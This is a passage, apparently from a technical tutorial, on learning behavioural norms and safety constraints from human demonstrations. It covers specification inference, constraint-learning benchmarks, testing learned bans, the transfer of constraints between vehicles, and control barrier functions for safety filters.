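In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) infer specifications, which are yes-or-no tests of a whole trajectory. They use the principle of maximum entropy to derive how probable the demonstrations are under each candidate specification, then search a large pool for the most probable candidate. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) extend this to causal entropy, which handles random outcomes better. The time needed for a direct calculation grows exponentially with the length of the task,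 but they reduce this to polynomial growth by storing the possible histories in a compact diagram that merges repeated parts.

An automaton is a convenient way to write such a test. It reads events one at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. The knocking rule needs three states: nobody has knocked yet, somebody has knocked, and the rule is broken. Entering the office moves the automaton from the first state to the third, but has no effect after a knock. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) breaks the search for such rules into a series of simpler problems, such as finding a small automaton that fits a set of example sequences.

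Specifications are also easy to combine. A robot that has to knock before entering and scan before delivering must satisfy both requirements. If an engineer adds two rewards instead, a gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. With 3 points for knocking and 5 for arriving a moment sooner, the robot will skip the knock. However, a specification allows no exceptions unless the rule itself includes them, as in "knock unless there is a fire". Baert and colleagues' decision trees also produce logical formulas, but each condition concerns the current measurements, so somebody would have to add a measurement that records whether anyone has knocked.

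One demonstration is consistent with far too many rules about order. A trip with ten different events contains 45 pairs of events, each of which the porter did in a particular order. If only one of these orders matters and the rest are equally likely to go either way, a second trip leaves about 22 false rules, and the expected number falls below one only after seven trips. People also tend to repeat a routine in the same order for no particular reason. If the porter does this, further trips by the same porter do not remove the false rules.

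### What people do and what they ought to do

The main objection to learning norms from behaviour is that behaviour is evidence of what people do, which is separate from what they ought to do. Part of the problem is that a routine that never varies looks exactly like a norm in a recording.

Gaurav and colleagues learned a constraint on speed and following distance from recordings of German motorways, where nobody knows the true constraint. They treated the situations drivers had been in as acceptable, and judged rival methods worse for penalising more of them. If many of the drivers were following too closely, a method that does well by this standard will permit doing so. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given flawed demonstrations, their method would learn a constraint that makes the flawed behaviour optimal.

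We can't tell from one demonstration whether a person is following a rule. Suppose a person plays one game of Pac-Man and eats no ghosts. The table lists four explanations and how we might expect the player to behave in two further situations.

| Why the player ate no ghosts | After learning that scared ghosts are safe to eat and worth 200 points | On seeing someone else eat one |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that it is wrong | Still avoids them | Objects |
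| Personally dislikes doing it | Still avoids them | Does not mind |
| Thought that all ghosts were dangerous | Starts to eat them | Is surprised |
| Never got close enough | Eats them when possible | Does not mind |

More games of the same kind would soon reveal the accident in the last row, but they could never distinguish the other three explanations, which all predict the same play. Correcting the player's mistake about the rules would eliminate the third explanation. Distinguishing a norm from a private dislike requires evidence beyond the player's own moves, such as how the player reacts to others.

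Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that someone who gives to a medical charity because people are dying has responded properly to the situation, while someone who gives the same sum to look good has not, though this difference in motive doesn't appear in a recording of the payment.

They also argue that nobody can call the norm-following Pac-Man policy moral, because its learned reward mixes the penalty for eating ghosts with ordinary rewards for playing well. The reward therefore defines no moral standard for judging an action. The weights above support this, since the same column has entries for winning, losing and eating ghosts. MESC-IRL might do better, because it keeps the known reward fixed and learns only how the demonstrator's reward differs from it. In this case, the true difference was a single penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. But the learned difference can include anything that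 makes a demonstrator depart from the score, such as a dislike or a mistake, so a person still has to decide whether it is a moral rule.

### Choosing the demonstrators

The obvious remedy is to learn only from people who behave well. A weaker version is to assume that most people do. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined human data into a single policy and gave the agent extra rewards or penalties according to that policy. They report that in three simulated situations, including one where a driver can rescue people, agents could make more positive ethical decisions than the human policies did, because the agents planned ahead. Glazier and colleagues expect such a method to find many false constraints, because it counts how often people take each action without keeping the set of constraints small.

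In Pac-Man, learning from the majority of players would fail, because most eat ghosts whenever they can. Choosing demonstrators carefully works, and it was nearly perfect in Noothigattu and colleagues' experiment because they built a demonstrator to avoid ghosts, but this means the norm came from the researchers. Careful selection can help people who recognise good conduct but cannot describe it, which is common, though it cannot reveal a norm to someone who would not recognise it. The learner will also copy a well-chosen demonstrator's other habits and dislikes.

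### Demonstrators with different priorities

If people who want different things all avoid the same place, a private preference becomes a less likely explanation. Suppose a second porter dislikes the crowded lift lobby so much that the corridor route is worth 2 points less to them, and they take the yard. The likelihood ratio in favour of a laboratory ban was 2.99 for the first porter's corridor trip. It is 6.4 for the second porter's trip, because the laboratory was much better than this porter's other options. Together the trips raise the probability of a ban from 10 per cent to 68 per cent, whereas two identical trips by the first porter would raise it to 50 per cent. The two porters' trips also prove that the yard is open.

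A learner that wrongly assumed both porters had the same preferences would still reach 50 per cent. If it had to infer the second porter's preferences from that one trip, it could explain the trip just as well by assuming that the porter liked the yard.

MOCI is a May 2026 method that Shah and colleagues designed for demonstrators with different objectives. The user specifies the number of demonstrator types, and the program repeats three steps.

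1. For each demonstration, estimate the probability that it came from each type.
2. Update each type's reward weights with maximum entropy IRL, counting each demonstration in proportion to that probability.
3. Add bans one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry do, judging each by the likelihood of all the demonstrations together.

MOCI was tested on small grids with 20 unlabelled demonstrations, ten from a simulated walker that prefers grass and ten from one that prefers rocks. Neither walker could enter water. On a 25-cell grid, the mean squared error of the learned constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for the feasibility network.

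Most of that advantage cannot come from modelling different priorities. When Shah and colleagues set MOCI to assume a single type of demonstrator, it still found 93.5 per cent of the forbidden cells on average, compared with 95.5 per cent for two types, and the error was 0.027 in both cases. Results varied across the 50 runs by much more than this difference. MOCI also banned some cells that neither walker had any reason to visit, most often when it had only a single demonstration.

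The constraint in the test is closer to a physical limit than to a norm, because the simulated walkers were unable to enter water and so had no choice about obeying it. MOCI learns only hard bans, and it won't learn a ban on any place that even one person has visited. If one person entered a forbidden place in an emergency, MOCI would miss the rule even if everyone else followed it.

In Pac-Man, an engineer could compare a player who wants points with one who wants to finish quickly. If neither eats ghosts, a preference for speed cannot explain both players' behaviour, because the first keeps giving up the 200 points for eating a ghost. A mistaken belief that all ghosts are dangerous could still explain why both avoid them.

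### Asking for reasons and writing rules down

Asking a player is the quickest way to find out why they avoid ghosts. They might answer "they can feel pain" or "it makes the game too easy", which lead to the same play in this maze but to different behaviour elsewhere. The first reason would also count against trapping ghosts for fun, and the second would not apply to a harder level. The orchestrator's record of which policy it used has no such implications, because it shows how the agent came to avoid a ghost but doesn't give a reason for avoiding one.

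Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish two kinds of explanation. People explain why an action is right overall by pointing to considerations for and against it, such as the fact that the ghost would suffer. To explain why suffering counts as a reason at all, they need a moral theory. People with very different theories may agree on the considerations, and an engineer can often use these without settling on a theory.

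People can give false reasons, though, or make them up afterwards, and a sincere answer can be mistaken. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a deliberately absurd 2016 example by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The best policy is to ask a companion and then do whatever the answer favours, which makes the agent exactly as good as its companion.

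The remaining option is for somebody to state the norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) builds on a supervisor program that reasons in defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations in which one rule can override another. The researchers gave Pac-Man a duty of benevolence, defined by a set of more detailed norms, and the agent behaved just as it did when a norm directly forbade eating ghosts. A written norm can include exceptions, and people can read it, argue about it and change it. They also don't have to guess whether it is a norm or only a habit.

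Because the two agents behave the same way, a learner that watched a recording of either one playing this game could not tell whether the norm was benevolence or a narrow rule about eating ghosts. The two norms would lead to different behaviour in any game that offered another way to hurt a ghost.

Demonstrations are more useful for filling in the details of a rule that somebody has already written. Staff may agree that only urgent parcels should go through the laboratory, but be unable to say how urgent a parcel must be. The porter's two trips then show that saving 1 point was not enough to justify that route, but saving 5 was. "Be benevolent to ghosts" also needs more detail, unlike "Never eat a ghost", and examples could show whether it forbids chasing a ghost without eating it.

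## Testing a learned constraint before relying on it

An engineer who has inferred a ban on entering the laboratory can test it before a robot uses it. The easiest test is to check the ban against a recording that was not used in training. The engineer can then compare the ban with known hazards and count the mistakes, train a new agent under the ban, and finally test it with a different reward or robot. The later tests take more work, but they come closer to the conditions the robot will meet.

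### Comparing the constraint with demonstrations

Agreement with the training demonstrations is weak evidence that a learned constraint is correct. Most methods for hard bans discard any ban that a demonstration breaks, so the remaining bans are certain to agree with the porter's trip. Training a robot under those bans and watching it copy the porter adds little, because the robot takes the corridor both when the learner bans only the laboratory and when it wrongly bans the yard.

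Liu, Luo and colleagues found the same problem on grids of 49 cells with four layouts of forbidden cells. Three of the four methods they tested produced agents that closely matched the expert. But the constraint maps those methods learned differed a lot from the true ones and usually marked too many cells as forbidden, even though two of the three included a term to discourage unnecessary bans.

Someone with two recordings can learn constraints from one, test them on the other, and then swap the two. This catches some false bans. For example, if the porter's held-out trip goes through the yard, the learner was wrong to ban the yard. But a constraint that forbids nothing always passes, so the engineer should also compute the held-out trip's probability under the maximum entropy model. With β = 1, a held-out yard trip has a probability of 0.09 with no bans, 0.27 with the laboratory banned,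 and 0 with the yard banned too. A held-out corridor trip would favour the false ban on the yard, just as the training trip did. The test therefore works only if the two trips differ, preferably in destination as well as route.

### Counting false bans and missed hazards

The engineer can compare the learned map with the true one in a simulator, or in a building where a safety officer has marked the floor plan. Suppose 10 of a floor's 100 squares are dangerous.

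| | Dangerous squares | Safe squares |
|---|---|---|
| Learner bans | 7 | 5 |
| Learner allows | 3 | 85 |

The learner is right about 92 squares, but a learner with no bans at all would be right about 90. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of bans that are correct, here 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. Low precision leads to needless detours. Recall is the share of dangerous squares that the learner bans, here 70 per cent, so it misses 30 per cent of the hazards.

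Even these figures give every square equal weight. Three missed hazards in a corner that no robot has a reason to visit may never cause an accident, while one on the shortest route could cause an accident on every trip. A single false ban can also block the only door to an office. To find out which mistakes matter, the engineer has to let an agent pursue the reward under the learned constraint.

### Training a new agent under the constraint

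The benchmark that Liu, Luo and colleagues built tests learned constraints by measuring the violation rate and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent earns before its first violation. Their VICRL results use the same two measures. An engineer needs both because an agent could avoid every violation by standing still.

The benchmark includes the small grids, five simulated robots and a motorway simulator. Each robot must stay on one side of a line, although its reward encourages crossing it. In the motorway simulator, the agent drives among cars replayed from recordings of German traffic, which are divided into 3,041 scenes. The table shows the limits the learners had to find and the violation rates of two simpler methods, which are the version of GAIL that uses the known reward and a plain classifier.

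| Task | Inputs | True limit | Violations, GAIL | Violations, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18 | Position at least −3 | 0% | 47% |
| Ant | 113 | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0% |
| Walker | 18 | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 4 | Position at least −0.015 | 100% | 58% |
| Swimmer | 10 | Position at most 0.5 | 42% | 84% |
| Motorway, speed | 76 | At most 40 m/s | 14% | 33% |
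| Motorway, gap | 76 | At least 20 m | 19% | 33% |

VICRL, which learns a distribution over constraints, generally did better than the other methods, though not on every task. GAIL broke both motorway rules less often, so it would have looked better than VICRL if judged by violation rate alone. But its cars kept leaving the road, which lowered its feasible rewards to −19.3 and −17.0, against −0.9 and 4.6 for VICRL.

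Liu, Luo and colleagues took their demonstrations from trained expert agents rather than real drivers, because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers follow. They penalised the agents for breaking the true constraint during training, recorded their runs and normally kept only those without violations. In a separate test, they put violations into 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations, which raised violation rates and lowered feasible rewards. The maximum entropy method that learns a single constraint was the most robust, but it too did much worse at 80 per cent.

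The limits are easier than real rules. Most are thresholds on a single measurement, and the researchers chose values that an agent could obey while still doing the task. The usual advice to stay two seconds behind the next car means a gap of 60 metres at 30 m/s. When the researchers tried that gap, even an agent trained with the true rule often drove off the road to keep its distance, so they settled on 20 metres. A method that recovers the 20-metre limit has learned the simulator's rule, which may be a poor rule for a real motorway.

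A bad result can also come from how the new agent was trained. The usual procedure adjusts the penalty λ as the agent learns, and it does not guarantee that the agent will obey even a correct constraint. Training another agent in the same way under the true constraint shows how much of the result is due to training. If that agent breaks the rule in 10 per cent of runs, and the agent trained under the learned constraint breaks it in 12 per cent, training accounts for most of the violations.

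An agent with no violations in 100 independent test runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand, at the same confidence, takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

### Testing a method on one or two demonstrations

Liu, Luo and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, so their results don't show which method works best with one or two. An engineer who has that few can borrow their approach on a small scale by planting a known constraint in a simulator, generating a single demonstration, running the learner, and repeating this many times. The engineer should also run the test with no constraint planted, to see how often the learner infers one that isn't there.

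We can work out the result for the three delivery routes without a simulator. Suppose the engineer uses Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, settings that gave the right answer for a corridor trip.

| What the learner does after one trip | Laboratory really banned | No ban |
|---|---|---|
| Bans the laboratory | 100% | 33% |
| Bans the corridor | 27% | 9% |

The learner always detects the real ban. But it also infers a ban on the laboratory in a third of the trials where the porter was free to use it, because the porter sometimes takes a longer route by chance. Whenever the porter goes through the yard, the learner infers a ban on the corridor as well. The engineer can use these rates to judge the one real result, provided the simulated porter behaves roughly like the real one.

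### Changing the reward

A learned constraint should still apply when the robot has a different goal. Researchers disagree about whether learning such a constraint requires a special method. Constraint learners such as the one by Malik and colleagues search simultaneously for the cost of each action, the penalty λ that enforces the limit, and the best policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth showed in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that ordinary IRL can often replace this joint search. If the learner may multiply any cost function by any positive number, it can absorb λ into the cost and only has to find one function to subtract from the known reward.

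The tests used the benchmark's five robots, with five training runs for each. The basic version had fewer violations than the maximum entropy constraint learner on most summary measures. An improved version also earned significantly more feasible reward. Most of the improvement came from a term that keeps the learned cost close to zero at the demonstrated states, where the expert presumably broke no rule.

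The comparison is somewhat uneven because Hugessen and colleagues trained their agents with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used for the benchmark's results. When they rebuilt the constraint learner with their own algorithm, it performed worse than the original. Results also varied widely between training runs. They conclude that IRL can compete with constraint inference, but do not claim that it is always better.

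In all of this, the robot kept the reward it had during learning. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the simpler method compromises safety when the reward changes, as with the penalised delivery robot that goes through the laboratory once repairs slow the corridor. They prove that a hard constraint does not have this weakness, but the guarantee covers only places that are forbidden in both environments and that the original demonstrator would have gained by entering, so it does not cover a boiler room that was never on a useful route.

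Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for constraint inference than for the other approach, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller. They also assume the learner can query any state it chooses, which a person with one recording cannot do.

Yue and colleagues then tested both approaches on four grids. After learning, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to a value between 2 and 15, and the rate of random moves from 5 to 10 per cent. Agents with the transferred reward correction entered forbidden cells. Agents with the transferred constraint ended up with no violations and earned about as much as the expert. Because the researchers changed the reward and the dynamics together, the test doesn't show which change caused the violations.

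The reply does not fully answer Hugessen and colleagues, who had proposed taking the learned function out of the reward for new tasks, treating it as a cost with a limit, and finding a new λ. Suppose IRL has learned a cost of 2 for the laboratory. With a limit of 0 on that cost, the robot stays out whatever the rewards are. But a network rarely outputs exactly 0. If it gives the corridor a cost of 0.01, a limit of 0 keeps the robot out of the corridor too, while a limit of 0.1 lets it enter the laboratory on one trip in 20. An engineer who uses the simpler method should therefore test the learned cost as a constraint, with several limits, rather than leave it in the reward.

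### Changing the dynamics

Suppose a driver approaches a wall at 10 m/s in a car that can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking)

which is 100 / 10 = 10 metres. A driver who never hits the wall is also never within 10 metres of it at that speed. The recordings would look exactly the same if the driver's rule were "do not hit the wall" or "do not get too close to stop".

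*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) showed that constraint inference tends to recover the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. The failure set contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as touching a wall. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure has become unavoidable.

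Their proof has two steps. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, since entering the tube leads to failure. The best behaviour is therefore the same whichever region the rule names. The next step concerns a learner that starts with no constraint and follows the maximum entropy model, so that it sometimes visits every state. An ideal classifier then gives each state a cost of

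log(learner's visits / expert's visits)

This cost is infinite at every state the expert never visits. If the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

One or two demonstrations don't come close to meeting that last condition. A learner given only the porter's single trip would assign the yard an infinite cost as well, so a small dataset produces the tube plus many false bans. Qadri and colleagues needed about 200 demonstrations, each with its own start and goal, for a simulated car driving around one round obstacle. They used Kim and colleagues' method and computed the true tubes separately. The learned regions looked similar to the tubes, and the region was larger for a car with weaker control over its speed and steering. The remaining errors came from places the demonstrations covered poorly.

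The tube depends on the vehicle. A lorry that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs twice the car's distance.

| Speed | Car cannot stop within | Lorry cannot stop within |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 80 m |

Suppose an engineer learns the constraint from the car and installs it in the lorry. At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, the constraint classifies the lorry as safe, although the lorry will hit the wall at 5 m/s even if it brakes fully from there. If the lorry's software checks only its current state, the lorry will start to brake at 10 metres and hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

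Retraining avoids this. A new policy trained with the lorry's real brakes and barred from the car's forbidden region has to start braking at 20 metres, because a lorry that brakes any later enters that region before it stops. Qadri and colleagues analysed such retrained policies, without testing them, and concluded that mistakes would be on the side of caution. They expected some needless caution even when the new vehicle is the less agile one. The lorry has none, because the car's region lies entirely inside its own, so a lorry that can still stop is outside both regions.

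A learned constraint can also be too strict. One learned from the lorry keeps the car 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although 10 metres would be enough. If the car's task starts 15 metres from the wall at that speed, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. For the car and the lorry, this leaves the car's region, which is closer to the wall but still forbids 10 metres of open road at 10 m/s. Only a vehicle that could stop almost instantly would reveal the wall itself. With few demonstrations, this method also removes many states that were wrongly forbidden, but it allows any hazard that even one learned constraint missed.

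### Changing the body

A new body can change the failure set as well as the tube. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and the constraint describes the position of its centre. When the car drives along a wall, its centre must stay at least 0.9 metres away. For a lorry 2.5 metres wide, that distance is 1.25 metres, so a lorry with its centre 1 metre from the wall satisfies the learned constraint but scrapes its side. Retraining with the lorry's brakes and steering does not help, because the constraint itself is wrong for the lorry.

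Qadri and colleagues assume that both systems have the same states and the same failure set, so their analysis does not cover this case. They suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, and a similar choice helps here. If the constraint uses the distance between the wall and the nearest point of the vehicle, the same limit works for both vehicles. Malik and colleagues successfully transferred a constraint from the Ant to a point robot using the two position coordinates, but both robots were constrained by the same line on the floor, so the transfer tested a new way of moving more than a new shape.

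Before transferring a constraint to a new robot, an engineer can list the measurements the constraint uses and ask which would mean something different on that robot. Testing should use the slowest, widest or heaviest robot that will use the constraint, and start from states near the edge of the permitted region.

### Turning the constraint into a safety filter

A control barrier function offers a way to enforce a constraint while a robot is moving. It is a function B of the robot's state that is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside. A safety filter looks at the action the robot was about to take and changes it as little as possible so that

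rate of change of B + α × B ≥ 0

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. On the edge, B is 0, so it may not fall any further and the robot stays inside.

For the car and the wall, we can use the spare stopping distance:

B = distance − speed² / (2 × 5)

With α = 0.5 and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter lets the car keep its speed 30 metres from the wall. At 20 metres it requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², and at 10 metres it requires the full 5 m/s².

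Writing B by hand requires knowing what to avoid. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, October 2025) presents a way to learn B from demonstrations. In place of a reward, the method uses a reference controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. It also requires a model of how the robot moves.

1. Run the reference controller with the current safety filter in a simulator.
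2. Train a constraint network to distinguish the states in these runs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Run the reference controller without the filter, and use the constraint network to label each state safe or unsafe.
4. Train a second network, the barrier function, on these labels, and return to step 1.

To save time, their main experiments used a barrier function only in the last round. Earlier rounds used a search over possible actions as the filter. The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels. All figures are percentages of runs.

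| Simulated system | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0 | 0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadcopter | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

For the pendulum, a "collision" means leaving a permitted range. Inferred labels worked nearly as well as true ones, except for the quadcopter, which hit the ground in about one run in six. Training the barrier function in every round reduced this to 9.3 per cent of runs, still much worse than with true labels. These results took 60 demonstrations for the quadcopter, 100 for the car and 150 for the point robot.

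The guarantee behind barrier functions holds only under several conditions. The robot must start inside the safe region, and its motion must match a known model in which the controls have a linear effect. B must also be a valid barrier function, meaning that everywhere in the region and slightly beyond it, some action within the robot's physical limits satisfies the inequality. A network trained on sampled states may fail this last condition between the samples, and Yang and Sibai note that neural barrier functions give up the guarantee of correctness. Anyone who needs the guarantee would have to verify the trained network separately.

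Even a verified function guarantees only that the robot stays where B is positive. If the demonstrations led the learner to miss a hazard, the filter will let the robot drive into it. The results also depend heavily on the cutoff at which the constraint network's output counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values between 0.3 and 0.6 and recommend choosing the value that performs best on validation data.

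The filter is also specific to the vehicle. If the lorry comes round a corner at 10 m/s with the wall 15 metres ahead, the car's function requires braking of 3.75 m/s², but the lorry can manage only 2.5 m/s², so the filter has no permitted action to choose.
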